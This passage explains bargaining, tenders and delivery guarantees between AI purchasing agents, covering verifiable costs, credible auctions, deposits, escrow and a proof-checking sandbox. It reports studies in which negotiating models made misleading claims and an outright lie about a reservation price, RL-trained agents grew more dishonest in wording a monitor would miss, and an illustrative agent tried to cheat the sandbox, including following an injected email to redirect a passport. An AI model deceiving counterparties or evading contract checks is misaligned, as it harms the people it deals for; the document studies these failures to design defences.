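A somewhat higher markup can make both sides better off than they would be without proof. With sealed offers and a cost of $400, the workshop expects $61 and the factory $88, averaged over the factory's possible values. At a fixed price of $550, the workshop expects $67.50 and the factory $101, because they trade 45% of the time instead of 35%. But once the factory has seen proof of the $400 cost, it would rather offer $400, so the two agents have to commit to the markup before the workshop proves its cost.

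Some workshops would refuse this arrangement, because a low-cost seller benefits when the buyer thinks its cost might be high. A workshop with zero cost expects $281 from sealed offers, since the factory bids knowing that the workshop's cost could be much higher. If the factory knew the cost was zero, the workshop could expect at most $250 under any rules.

### Who names the price

If the workshop can instead make a final offer, it sets its price halfway between its cost and $1,000, which balances a higher profit per sale against fewer sales. With a cost of $400, it asks for $700 and sells 30% of the time. Whatever the cost, this pricing rule realises 75% of the possible gains.

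Proving the cost makes no difference here. The factory compares the price with its own value, and the workshop's cost affects neither. The missing quarter of the gains comes entirely from the factory's private value, which the workshop has to guess. (Proof would matter if a high cost were a sign of quality, since the factory might then value the part more.)

If the factory names the price instead, it offers half its value when it doesn't know the cost and exactly the cost when it does.

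| How the agents set the price | Workshop expects | Factory expects | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, no proof | $70 | $70 | 84% |
| Workshop names the price, with or without proof of cost | $83 | $42 | 75% |
| Factory names the price, no proof | $42 | $83 | 75% |
| Factory names the price, workshop proves its cost | $0 | $167 | 100% |

A seller whose agent can be read therefore gains more by proving that it won't haggle than by proving its cost. The workshop gains an average of $83 if its program posts one price and rejects everything else, but nothing if it shows its accounts to a factory that makes the final offer. The factory would prefer that the workshop prove its cost, as would anyone who cares only about the total gain.

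The same holds with the roles reversed. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) study a seller that can imperfectly check which group a buyer belongs to, as shops do with student discounts. If the check reveals nothing, the seller posts one price. As the check gets more accurate, the most profitable prices move gradually towards the most each buyer would pay, which would leave the buyer no gain.

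### What silence means

A party also reveals something when it could prove its claim but chooses not to. Suppose a repair firm has finished an emergency job for the factory, which agreed to reimburse it for the parts. The parts cost $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500, each equally likely, and the firm has the receipts. If the firm doesn't show them, the factory's agent will pay its best estimate of the cost.

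If silence told the factory nothing, its best estimate of the firm's cost would be the average, $300. But a firm that paid $400 or $500 would then show its receipts, so a silent firm must have paid $300 or less, and the estimate falls to $200. A firm that paid $300 would now show its receipts too, which lowers the estimate to $150, and then so would a firm that paid $200. Only a firm that paid $100 has no reason to show its receipts, so the factory can infer that a silent firm paid $100. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument, often called *unravelling*, in separate papers in 1981.

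This no longer works if some firms have no proof. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, each party either has conclusive evidence or has none, and nobody else knows which. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) uses this model to work out the best rules for several allocation problems. If half of all repair firms have lost their receipts, the factory's estimate for a silent firm is about $257. Firms that paid $300 or more show their receipts if they can. A firm that paid $100 withholds its receipts and receives $157 too much, while a firm that paid $500 and lost its receipts receives $243 too little.

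Costly proof has a similar effect. If an auditor charged $60 to certify the receipts, the firm that paid $200 would stay silent, because certification would raise its price by only $50. It would then receive $150, as would the firm that paid $100. Unravelling also requires the factory's agent to know which way the other side would like to mislead it. A customer, for example, may want to look rich when asking for credit and poor when asking for a discount. Unravelling never starts if proof earns nothing. When the factory sets the price and pays exactly the proven cost, even the workshop with the highest cost has no reason to prove it.

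### Which proof to ask for

A genuine document may still leave a claim unproven. In the heat-pump negotiation, an invoice for 7,500 proves that the firm was billed that amount. A firm that later got a rebate of 1,400 would have the same invoice, so the invoice can't show whether the firm's cost was 7,500 or 6,100. A signed statement from the wholesaler giving the net amount paid could show this.

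Ben-Porath and colleagues define evidence so that each piece corresponds to the set of parties who could present it. For example, a house deed with someone's name on it proves only that that person is among those who own a house. The household's agent should therefore ask which other firms could have produced each document.

In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied parties that can imitate some others but not all. Ball and Kattwinkel adapt an example from their work, retold here with three suppliers. Besides its own papers, supplier A can produce B's, B can produce C's, and C can produce A's. A buyer wants to deal with A and B but not C. If it asks each supplier to prove who it is and admits any that show A's or B's papers, C can get in with A's. If it instead asks every supplier for B's papers, only A and B can comply.

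In this example, the buyer gets the result it wants only if A presents B's papers. This breaks an assumption economists can usually make, that asking each party for the truth loses nothing. Green and Laffont showed that the assumption is safe if, whenever A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C. A buyer's agent that accepts several kinds of certificate should check that this condition holds before relying on a form that asks suppliers to describe themselves.

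Another limit is that anyone can fail a test on purpose. A supplier could reasonably give better payment terms to buyers who prove they have a large budget, but it couldn't reserve a discount for buyers who fail to prove it, because a rich buyer can withhold the proof.

Ben-Porath and colleagues also prove that, in a class of problems that includes allocating a scarce good without charging for it, the party that receives the evidence gains nothing by committing in advance to how it will respond. Suppose a supplier has one early delivery slot and wants to give it to the customer with the most urgent need. An urgent customer with proof will show it anyway, and a promise can't help one without proof. A customer with little need may be hiding evidence of that, and the supplier could get the customer to reveal it by promising a reward. But the only reward available is a better chance at the slot,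 which the supplier wants to deny that customer.

Price bargaining falls outside this class. The theorem applies only when all types of a party agree about which outcomes are equally good. A workshop whose cost is $400 is indifferent between selling at $400 and not selling, while one whose cost is $300 would much prefer to sell. The buyer can also use money to reward disclosure without defeating its purpose, as the agreed markup does. A customer that only has to allocate a slot can decide after seeing the evidence, but a buyer that wants to see a seller's costs should make a binding commitment first.

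### Prices based on estimates

So far the factory has known exactly what the part is worth to it. In practice, the two agents may estimate that value from different data. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), a theoretical working paper, models a seller's agent that sets a personal price for each buyer and a buyer's agent that decides whether to accept it. Under fixed rules set by their principals, the seller's agent must leave the buyer a certain share of the seller's estimate of the value, and the buyer's agent insists on a certain share of the buyer's estimate.

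Two identical rules can still block a trade. In one of Xie's numerical settings, scaled to dollars, an item is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $3,000. The seller's data point to the right value 78% of the time, and the buyer's 72%. Suppose the seller's data point to the high value, the buyer's point to the low one, and both rules leave the buyer 20%.

| | Estimated value | 80% of the estimate |
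|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent, from its own data | $2,560 | It asks for $2,048 |
| Buyer's agent, from its own data | $1,560 | It accepts up to $1,248 |
| Either agent, if it knew both sets of data | about $2,160 | about $1,730 |

The seller could attest that its pricing program followed the rule. This would rule out a secret surcharge, but the price would still be $2,048 and the buyer would still refuse. The seller could instead attest what its data showed, which Xie calls signal attestation. Unlike attesting the rule, this can justify a higher price, because it raises the buyer's limit to about $1,730. The buyer still refuses because the seller's estimate doesn't account for what the buyer knows. They trade only if the seller also gets the buyer's data or learns the buyer's limit. Xie suggests that the buyer could prove a limit without revealing its full valuation.

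Either attestation is useful only if it might change the decision. If the seller always charges one price after a high signal and another after a low one, the buyer can already infer the signal from the price. Proof that the seller followed the rule might still be useful, because a dishonest program could have produced the same price.

Xie also shows how proof can relax the rules the principals choose. In one example, a seller that can't prove its restraint lets its agent charge whatever is most profitable, and the buyer responds by demanding a larger share. With attestation, the seller adopts a restrained rule and the buyer adopts a more permissive one. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before subtracting the cost of attesting. The effect is this large partly because Xie assumes that attestation raises the credible share of the seller's restraint from 20% to 100%.

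Sellers may provide too little verification or too much. A seller that pays for attestation doesn't count what the buyer gains by inspecting less and refusing fewer good deals by mistake, or what other sellers gain from less suspicious customers, so it may buy less than would be best for everyone. But if proof of a high signal only persuades the buyer to pay more for something it would have bought anyway, the seller has a reason to spend money on proof that shifts money from the buyer without creating any value. A marketplace that wants to subsidise attestation should start with proof that a seller's pricing rule is restrained.

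### How often AI agents lie, and what lying earns them

The theory assumes that agents ignore claims that anyone can freely make. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether AI agents do this, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model haggled with itself, as both buyer and seller, over ten cheap groceries such as rice, soap and tinned tuna.

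Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent a message and an offer at the same time, and if the buyer's offer met or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The experimenters drew new reservation prices for every negotiation. Depending on the condition, both agents knew both prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's exact price knew the range it was drawn from. There were 80 negotiations in each condition, or 320 per model.

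GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and both reservation prices, and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 is an outright lie about one's own reservation price, 1 is a technically true but misleading claim, and 2 is keeping quiet without misleading. On the credulity scale, 2 means that an agent evaluates claims critically, and 3 means that it tends to believe them.

| Model | Informed side's honesty (seller, buyer) | Uninformed side's credulity (buyer, seller) | Uninformed side's share of the gain (buyer, seller) |
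|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09, 1.02 | 2.58, 2.59 | 70%, 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04, 1.01 | 2.28, 2.61 | 69%, 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20, 1.16 | 2.25, 2.35 | 66%, 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13, 1.26 | 2.31, 2.51 | 59%, 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25, 1.23 | 2.48, 2.69 | 58%, 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe misleading statements as consistent and outright lies as rare, though they report average scores rather than a count of lies. In one outright lie, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent selling a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30 when its true limit was $1.32, and it sold the loaf for $2.30. The uninformed agents were somewhat too trusting on average. When neither side knew the other's figure, most became more sceptical, with credulity scores from 1.44 to 2.05.

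The informed side did not come out ahead by misleading the other. Theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain, but in all five models the uninformed side took most of it. Of the paper's two explanations for the uneven prices, the one that fits better is that the informed agent moved its price towards an extreme opening offer from the uninformed one. An informed seller has little reason to ask for more than it knows the buyer will pay, while an uninformed buyer may well open below the seller's cost. The other explanation, credulity, fits less well because the credulous side got the better deal.

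This is weak evidence that a principal can safely reveal its reservation price. The experimenters supplied the information, and the exposed agent's instructions didn't mention that the other side had it. An agent that had just proved its own limit might open more timidly. The agents reached agreement in at least 97.5% of negotiations in every condition, but this doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, because the buyer's range always began where the seller's ended, so a price at that boundary would have suited both sides. The honesty scores come from a single model that was itself one of the negotiators.

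Training for profit made the agents more dishonest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward another small model, Qwen3-8B, for its share of the gain. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the available gain, and their honesty score fell by about 0.35. Trained sellers moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and their honesty fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the second method, the untrained buyer paid more on average than the item was worth to it.

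The trained agents' language stayed bland. In one example, a trained agent selling salt wrote that it wanted a fair price that benefits both parties and asked for $7.00. The salt was worth $6.17 to the buyer, and they settled at $6.50, so the buyer overpaid by 33 cents. A monitor that looks for aggressive or deceptive wording would probably miss this, so the buyer's principal needs a check on the price. When the experimenters trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the amount available.

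Extreme offers also did well in a larger tournament, run mostly at Yale. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 negotiate 15,000 times over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and neither side could see the other's reservation price. The tournament didn't score honesty, but an opening price is an unverifiable hint about cost.

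When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs, but it then made large concessions. It captured 77% of the gain on average and still closed 95.6% of the deals in which a profitable price existed, the highest rate of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, got the smallest share of the gain (24%) and closed the fewest deals.

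In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides. When o3 was the buyer in these negotiations, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. Their instructions prohibited this and required them to calculate their profit before every offer. Ordinary code that rejected any sale below the seller's cost would have prevented these losses.

Software that checks agents' moves may also improve the average deal less than its designers hope. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a layer that verifies moves during a negotiation. The layer's clearest measured benefit was more consistent results rather than higher average efficiency.

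### How exact a proof should be

A seller can prove its exact cost, or it can prove only that a deal is possible. *Who Should Know What?* compared the two in bargaining between AI agents. Costs and values fell between 20 and 100. Some pairs of agents learned only whether the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, and others learned both exact figures.

Exact figures often produced more deals, but the deals were less equal. When two copies of GPT-5.1 could exchange four messages, exact figures raised the agreement rate from 70% to 93%. The average balance score, which is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side takes everything, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If every deal had the same split, that would be a change from 70–30 to about 94–6. Other models improved. With six messages, seven of the ten did better with exact figures when disagreements counted as zero.

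Who benefited depended on the order of moves. When only two messages were allowed, an offer and a reply accepting or refusing it, GPT-5.1 sellers with exact figures got 97% of the gain if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. With six messages, the shares were 75% and 33%. A side about to reveal an exact figure should therefore insist on making an offer itself.

In tests that paired different models, exact figures helped every pair when the possible gain was small, probably because the agents might otherwise have missed the narrow range of acceptable prices. When the gain was large, exact figures worsened the results for every pair that included GPT-5.1.

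These experiments revealed both sides' figures, so they don't directly test one-sided proof. They do suggest that an auditor or a secure program could usefully compare the two figures privately and report only whether a deal is possible. A seller will find it harder to hide its exact cost on its own by proving something vague. If the workshop proves that its cost is "at least $380", the factory can infer that the cost is close to $380, because the workshop would have proved "at least $390" if it could. A range hides the cost better if someone else has fixed it in advance, such as a marketplace that certifies costs in bands of $200.

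### Steps for the side that can prove its claims

A seller or buyer with good evidence can use it in this order.

1. Start with facts that change what the deal is worth to the other side. Proof that a heat pump uses little electricity can raise what the household will pay. Proof of what the pump cost the firm mainly tells the household how low it can go.
2. Before revealing a cost or a budget, settle how the price will follow from it. The workshop could offer to open its accounts if the factory's agent is first bound to pay cost plus $150, or to decline if the part isn't worth that much. If the factory's agent can't prove that it is bound, an escrow deposit that the factory loses by backing out for any other reason could take its place, though they would then need a way to settle what the reason was.
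3. If the other side won't agree to a formula, keep the cost private and post a fixed price from a program that it can read. This loses some sales, but it doesn't invite an offer at cost.
4. Ask for something that the other side can deliver even though its claims can't be checked. Payment in advance, a larger order or a fee for a reserved price doesn't depend on its honesty. If it does have some evidence, the most useful piece may be proof of the highest price it could accept, as long as it is willing to show it.
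5. Explain any gap before the other agent notices it. If the wholesaler doesn't issue net statements, the firm should get the wholesaler to confirm that, because the household may otherwise assume that the firm is hiding a rebate.
6. Leave out claims that the evidence doesn't support. Whatever the rules of conduct say about bluffing, a firm that documents everything except its "lowest possible price" has marked that claim as the one to doubt.
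7. Put the reservation price in private code that can block a deal. The language model can then argue as well as it likes without being talked into a loss.

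## Run a tender and secure delivery

A buyer has to choose a supplier and then get what that supplier promised, and a different side can cheat at each step. During a tender, the buyer's agent sees every bid while each supplier sees only its own, so the suppliers have to trust the buyer. Once the buyer has paid, it has to trust the supplier to deliver.

### An invented bid

Suppose a factory's agent invites two suppliers to bid for a job that would cost one of them 60 and the other 80. The lowest bidder gets the job, and the factory pays it the second-lowest bid. A supplier's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so each does best to bid its true cost. If the first supplier bid 70 instead of 60, it wouldn't be paid more, and it would lose the job if the other supplier bid 65. So it bids 60, receives 80 and makes a profit of 20.

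The factory's agent could instead report that the second-lowest bid was 61. The winner would then receive 61 and earn 1. The winner couldn't detect the lie, because a third supplier might really have bid 61.

Human auctioneers have used the same trick when selling. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) cites an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. It also cites online advertising exchanges that raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

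Inventing a bid just above the winner's saves the factory money only while suppliers believe it follows the rules. Suppose there are two suppliers, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The factory pays 66.7 on average if it runs the tender honestly, and about 33.3 if it always invents a bid. But suppliers who expect the invented bid will assume they will be paid only what they bid, so they will add a margin to their costs. The average payment then returns to 66.7, and the factory no longer learns the suppliers' true costs from their bids.

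### Akbarpour and Li's trilemma

Akbarpour and Li call a deviation from the rules *safe* if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe deviation. They study a seller who wants the highest price, but the results also apply to a buyer who wants the lowest.

They prove that no auction that maximizes the auctioneer's profit can have all three properties in this table.

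| How the tender works | Takes one round | Suppliers do best to bid their true cost | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the winner the second-lowest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay the winner its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lower the price until one supplier is left | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof assumes only the winner pays or receives money, and the bidders' private figures are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution. It also assumes the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. The problem would disappear if all the suppliers announced their bids publicly at the same time, but suppliers often want to hide their prices from competitors.

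If the factory pays the winner its own bid, an invented bid can't reduce the payment. A supplier that bid 80 and won knows it should receive 80. Akbarpour and Li's slides *Credible Mechanisms* (2018) list procurement among the common uses of this format. But suppliers have to guess how much margin to add. With costs between 0 and 100 and one rival, the best bid is halfway between the supplier's cost and 100, so the two suppliers bid 80 and 90. The factory pays 80, as it would in the honest tender above. But if the lower-cost supplier overestimates its rival's costs and bids 95, the higher-cost supplier gets the job.

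In the third format, the price starts at 100 and falls step by step. Each supplier stays in until the price reaches its cost, a strategy its agent can follow with a single line of ordinary code. The supplier with a cost of 80 leaves at 80, and the other gets the job at that price.

The factory's agent could pretend that the rival is still bidding and let the price keep falling, but the remaining supplier might then leave too. Suppose the job is worth 200 to the factory. If it stops at 80, it gains 120. If it continues to 70, it gains 130, but only if the remaining supplier's cost is below 70. The factory knows only that this cost is somewhere between 0 and 80, so the chance of that is 7/8 and the average gain is 113.75. The factory does better to stop, even though no supplier can see what the others are doing.

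This format may need many messages, which rules it out for advertising auctions that have to finish in milliseconds. For two purchasing agents, going from 100 to 80 in steps of 1 should take little time or computation.

### When the buyer's limit is secret

So far we have assumed that the suppliers know the highest price the factory would accept. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even paying the winner its own bid isn't credible if the auctioneer has a private limit and reveals it to each bidder separately.

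Their example, adapted to a tender, has two suppliers, each with a cost of 60 or 120 with equal probability. The job is worth either 180 or 138 to the factory, and only the factory knows which. If it is worth 180, the factory's best plan is to accept bids up to 120, and a low-cost supplier will then bid 80. If it is worth 138, the best plan is to accept no bid above 60.

Suppose the job is worth 180, and the first supplier bids 80. The factory then tells the second supplier that its limit is 60. Half the time the second supplier accepts 60, and otherwise the factory takes the first bid of 80. It pays 70 on average instead of 80, and neither supplier sees anything suspicious. A supplier that expects this will bid higher, so the factory ends up worse off because it couldn't commit to not doing this.

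The factory can fix this by announcing its limit publicly before anyone bids, but Banchio and colleagues warn that it could still make a side deal with one supplier before the announcement. The falling price resists both tricks because the factory can always return to the first supplier. It gains more by letting the two compete than by quoting a false limit to one of them.

### Sealed commitments and fines

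Cryptography can make the second-price format credible with only one extra round. In a *commitment scheme*, a bidder sends a string that reveals nothing about its bid but prevents it from changing that bid later. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, start with a simple version:

1. Each supplier sends the factory's agent a commitment to its bid.
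2. The agent forwards all the commitments to all the suppliers.
3. Each supplier opens its commitment, and the agent forwards the opened bids.

The factory can still invent suppliers, but it has to choose their bids before it sees the real ones. If it had to open every invented bid, the lowest one would work like a price limit chosen in advance, which the factory could have set openly.

This scheme is weak because nobody can force a bidder to open its commitment. The factory can plant bids of 61, 65, 70 and 75, wait for the real bids, and open only the planted ones above the lowest real bid. If the lowest real bid is 60, it opens all four and pays 61. If the lowest real bid is 68, it hides 61 and 65 and pays 70. Cancelling the tender whenever a bid stays sealed would let anyone sabotage it by committing and disappearing. Starting again would be unfair because the factory would already have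 learned some of the suppliers' costs.

Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining any bidder that doesn't open its commitment and giving the money to the winner. Suppose there is one real supplier, whose cost is equally likely to be 60 or 80, and the factory's limit is 80. Without fines, the factory can plant a bid of 60. It opens this bid if the supplier bids 60 and leaves it unopened if the supplier bids 80, so it pays 70 on average instead of 80. A fine of 20 removes the gain, because the factory saves 20 half the time and pays the fine the other half.

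The fine needed depends on how much cheating could earn. For a seller, Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the best minimum price is enough if very high values are sufficiently rare. If they are too common, there may be no large enough fine, because an enormous invented bid occasionally earns enough to outweigh all the fines. In a tender, the price can't fall below zero, so a fine larger than the job's value to the factory is always enough. The factory would rather open every bid and buy nothing than hide one and pay the fine.

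The winner received every commitment, so it can work out what it is owed by counting those that stayed sealed. But the factory's invented suppliers won't pay, so a third party should hold the money for the fines before bidding starts. The scheme should also be *non-malleable*, meaning nobody can turn a sealed bid into a related one, such as "one less than this", without knowing what is in it. Protocols that rely on most participants being honest don't help here, because the factory can register a thousand fake suppliers.

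According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Chitra and colleagues later adapted this auction to run over any public broadcast channel. Ganesh and Zhang extended it to some cases with several winners and showed that it stops being credible when the rules about who can win together become too complex.

The factory could also run the tender in an attested program that keeps all the bids secret until the deadline and then opens every one, which would make fines unnecessary. The program couldn't distinguish real suppliers from invented ones, but the factory would have to write any fake bids without seeing the real ones. The suppliers would also need to know that the factory can't run the program again with different fake bids once it has seen the result.

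### A cheat can outbid honest suppliers

Even a fair tender can choose a supplier that never intends to do the work. If the factory pays in advance, such a supplier has no costs and can bid less than any honest competitor. The factory should therefore decide how it will secure delivery and tell the suppliers before it asks for bids, since any security they have to provide affects their costs.

Paying only after delivery removes the supplier's temptation but gives the buyer a reason not to pay. It works well if the buyer is the verifiable side, for example because its attested program releases the money after inspection. The rest of this section mostly covers suppliers that nobody can check and buyers that may be no easier to trust.

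### Deposits

In the trust game, the company earns $25,000 if its AI manages Alice's savings honestly and $150,000 if it steals them, so cheating gains it $125,000. If the company first gives a neutral third party a $125,000 deposit, which it loses if it cheats, it no longer gains anything by cheating. A slightly larger deposit makes honesty strictly better. Alice doesn't need to read the AI's code, because she is relying on the company's interest in getting its deposit back.

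She does need to be able to prove that it cheated. If she can do so only half the time, the company loses the deposit in only half the cases, and it takes a deposit of 250 to remove the gain. In general,

deposit = gain from cheating / probability of proof.

A judge that sometimes convicts honest companies makes this harder. Let *d* be the chance that the judge convicts a cheat and *f* the chance that it convicts an honest company. The deposit must be at least 125/(*d* − *f*). If *d* is 50% and *f* is 5%, the minimum deposit is about 278, and an honest company expects to lose about 14 of its 25 in profit to wrong verdicts. If *f* is 10%, the minimum deposit is 312.5 and the expected loss is 31.25, so an honest company would refuse the job. For these payoffs, a deposit works only if the judge is at least six times as likely to convict a cheat as an honest company.

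Alice shouldn't receive the whole deposit if the company forfeits it. She loses 100 if the company cheats, so receiving all 250 would give her a reason to invent a complaint. The third party could pay her 100 and give the rest to someone unconnected with either side.

Deposits also tie up money. If the company could earn 10% a year elsewhere, leaving 125 with a third party for a year would cost it 12.5, half its profit from the deal. And a deposit based on the usual gain from cheating won't stop a cheat who finds an unusually large one. Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring agents and penalising them afterwards isn't enough when cheating can occasionally pay enormous sums, and cite exploits that caused losses of $20 million.

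### Splitting the job into stages

Alice could reduce the deposit by handing over her savings in ten equal parts and stopping as soon as the company cheats. From each part, the company earns 2.5 if it is honest and 15 if it steals.

Without a deposit, this still fails. In the tenth stage the company has no future business with Alice to protect, so it will steal. Alice foresees this and doesn't hand over the tenth part. The ninth stage is then the last one, so the company will steal there, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the first.

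A deposit of 12.5 removes the gain from cheating in the last stage. It also covers the earlier stages, where the company would lose its future profits as well. Staging therefore cuts the deposit from 125 to 12.5, or from 250 to 25 if Alice can prove only half of all thefts.

Unequal stages can reduce the deposit further. Early in the job, the company has more future profit to lose, so Alice can trust it with larger amounts. If the first stage covers about 20% of her savings and each later stage is one-sixth smaller than the one before, the tenth and last covers about 4%. A deposit of about 4.8 is then enough for all ten stages.

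This works only if the job can be divided and Alice can check each part before she continues. She can withdraw her savings after one stage, but part of a heat pump is no use to a household. Ordinary purchases may still have natural stages, such as delivery, installation and the first month of operation.

### Why two strangers can't swap fairly

Suppose one agent is selling the key to an encrypted dataset, and another is paying with a digital token. Neither trusts the other, so each needs a guarantee that it will receive the other's item if it gives up its own. Exchanging messages may not be enough to provide that guarantee, however well the exchange is designed.

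When an exchange starts, neither agent can obtain the other's item without further help, but by the end both must be able to. Messages arrive one at a time, so one agent gains this ability before the other. If it then stops replying, it can get what it wanted and the other can't. Adding more messages changes when this happens but doesn't prevent it.

Ferreira and Weinberg note that researchers have proved impossibility results for protocols whose participants can quit partway, at least without financial incentives. Fines and deposits can make quitting unprofitable, but someone has to hold the money and decide who loses it. Sending the key in small pieces keeps either agent from getting far ahead. But if the earlier pieces are useless without the last one, the last stage poses the same problem as before.

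A trusted third party secures the exchange by collecting both items before releasing either. The third party can be a program instead of a person or company, as long as it can hold both items and neither side can alter it or stop it halfway. A program can hold a token or a key, but it can't hold physical goods such as a heat pump, so it has to rely on someone's report that they arrived.

### Escrow and the agents that judge delivery

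Several new payment systems for AI agents include *escrow*, in which a third party holds money or goods and releases them when agreed conditions are met. Mao and colleagues describe one such system, the Agent Commerce Protocol, which runs on the Virtuals platform. Two agents negotiate and sign the terms, and the payment and the deliverables go into escrow. An *evaluator agent* judges whether the work meets the terms, and the money goes to the supplier or back to the buyer.

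ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from March 2026, builds on this design. Its proposers say they observed more than $3 million in transactions between agents on the Virtuals platform with no escrow or verification, though nobody has audited the figure. OKX still described the escrow and dispute features of its Agent Payments Protocol as forthcoming when Mao and colleagues surveyed it.

The Machine Payments Protocol also supports a form of staged exchange. A buyer's agent puts money into an escrow-backed channel, signs small vouchers as it uses a service, and stops signing if the service stops working. This suits data feeds and access to AI models because a supplier can deliver them in very small pieces.

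An evaluator makes it possible to use escrow for work that no simple rule can judge, such as a translation or a market report. But both sides then depend on the evaluator. Mao and colleagues warn that a compromised evaluator gives attackers a new way in, and bribing the evaluator could work just as well. An evaluator that earns 50 for judging a job worth 9,000 has little to lose by taking a bribe unless it also puts down a deposit, which requires someone to judge the evaluator.

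### The travel contract

Escrow makes breaking a promise less profitable, but it doesn't prevent an agent from taking a harmful action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, proposes a proof-checking gate that does prevent this. The gate covers every action the supplier's agent requests, not only bookings.

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The two sides sign a contract with these terms:

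- The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros to travel costs, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The agency earns a separate fee of 300 euros, held in escrow, once all three nights are booked and the visa is granted.
- If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass first, the 300 euros go back to the family.

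Both sides also choose an *expert*, a specific AI model with a specific prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Neither side can change the model or prompt after signing.

The agency's agent runs inside a sandbox called the *Airlock*. Both sides can read its software and use remote attestation to check that it is running. The Airlock holds the passport and the 300 euros. The agent can affect the outside world only through a short list of tools, which let it ask for a rating, book a room, download mail, send the passport or claim the fee.

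The paper illustrates this with an agent that tries to cheat. It first requests a booking at the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock rejects the request. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros.

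Next, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. It tries and fails, because it can't prove that the recipient is the designated consulate. It also claims the fee before the visa arrives and fails again. Once the visa has arrived, the same claim succeeds and the Airlock pays the agency. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so it can't withhold the fee after the agency has done the work.

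The Airlock checks only whether the requested action would comply with the contract, so it doesn't need to detect that the agent is seeking a commission or that the email is an attack.

### What each proof has to show

For every request, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove, because otherwise the agent could prove something easier. The statement covers every situation consistent with what the agent can see and every result the tool might produce. The agent can use any model or software to find the proof. The Airlock then checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it.

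The budget proof is simple arithmetic. The first booking commits 900 euros, so the agent can make another booking of *q* only if 900 + *q* is at most 2,000. Two more nights at 500 euros each bring the total to 1,900. A fixed limit of 600 euros per night would also have protected the budget, but it would have rejected this plan at the first booking.

The Airlock records the maximum cost of a booking before it sends the payment instruction. If the connection fails and no reply arrives, the 900 euros still count, because the hotel may charge them later. For every payment,

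amount charged ≤ limit given to the payment provider ≤ amount recorded.

The recorded amounts add up to at most 2,000 euros, so the charges do too, even those that arrive after the contract ends.

The Airlock also runs checks between the agent's requests, because some contracts could fail while the agent does nothing. Suppose an agent rents computers at 50 euros an hour with a budget of 1,000 euros, and shutting them down takes up to an hour. The Airlock has to start the shutdown before the bill passes 950 euros. An action that used up the 50 euros reserved for the shutdown would fail its proof.

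Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout the contract, whatever the agent does, as long as their assumptions about the system and its surroundings are true. They have also written the proofs in the language Lean, so a computer can check them. They haven't yet measured how often agents can find the proofs they need in time, or how much useful work gets done. The paper covers one agent under one contract, and they leave the case of several agents sharing the same resources for later work.

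### What the two sides still have to trust

The contract's precise terms, or *specification*, can fail to express what the family wants. In one of the paper's examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that their dates must match, so the agent could satisfy every term and still arrange a useless trip. The paper suggests using other AI agents to look for such results before anyone signs.

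The expert can be wrong, or the agency can learn to fool it. Keeping the model and the prompt fixed prevents the agency from asking again until it gets a better answer. But if the agency has access to the same model, it can then test photos and descriptions in private until a bad hotel scores 7. The family should therefore insist that the expert use evidence from a source the agency doesn't control.

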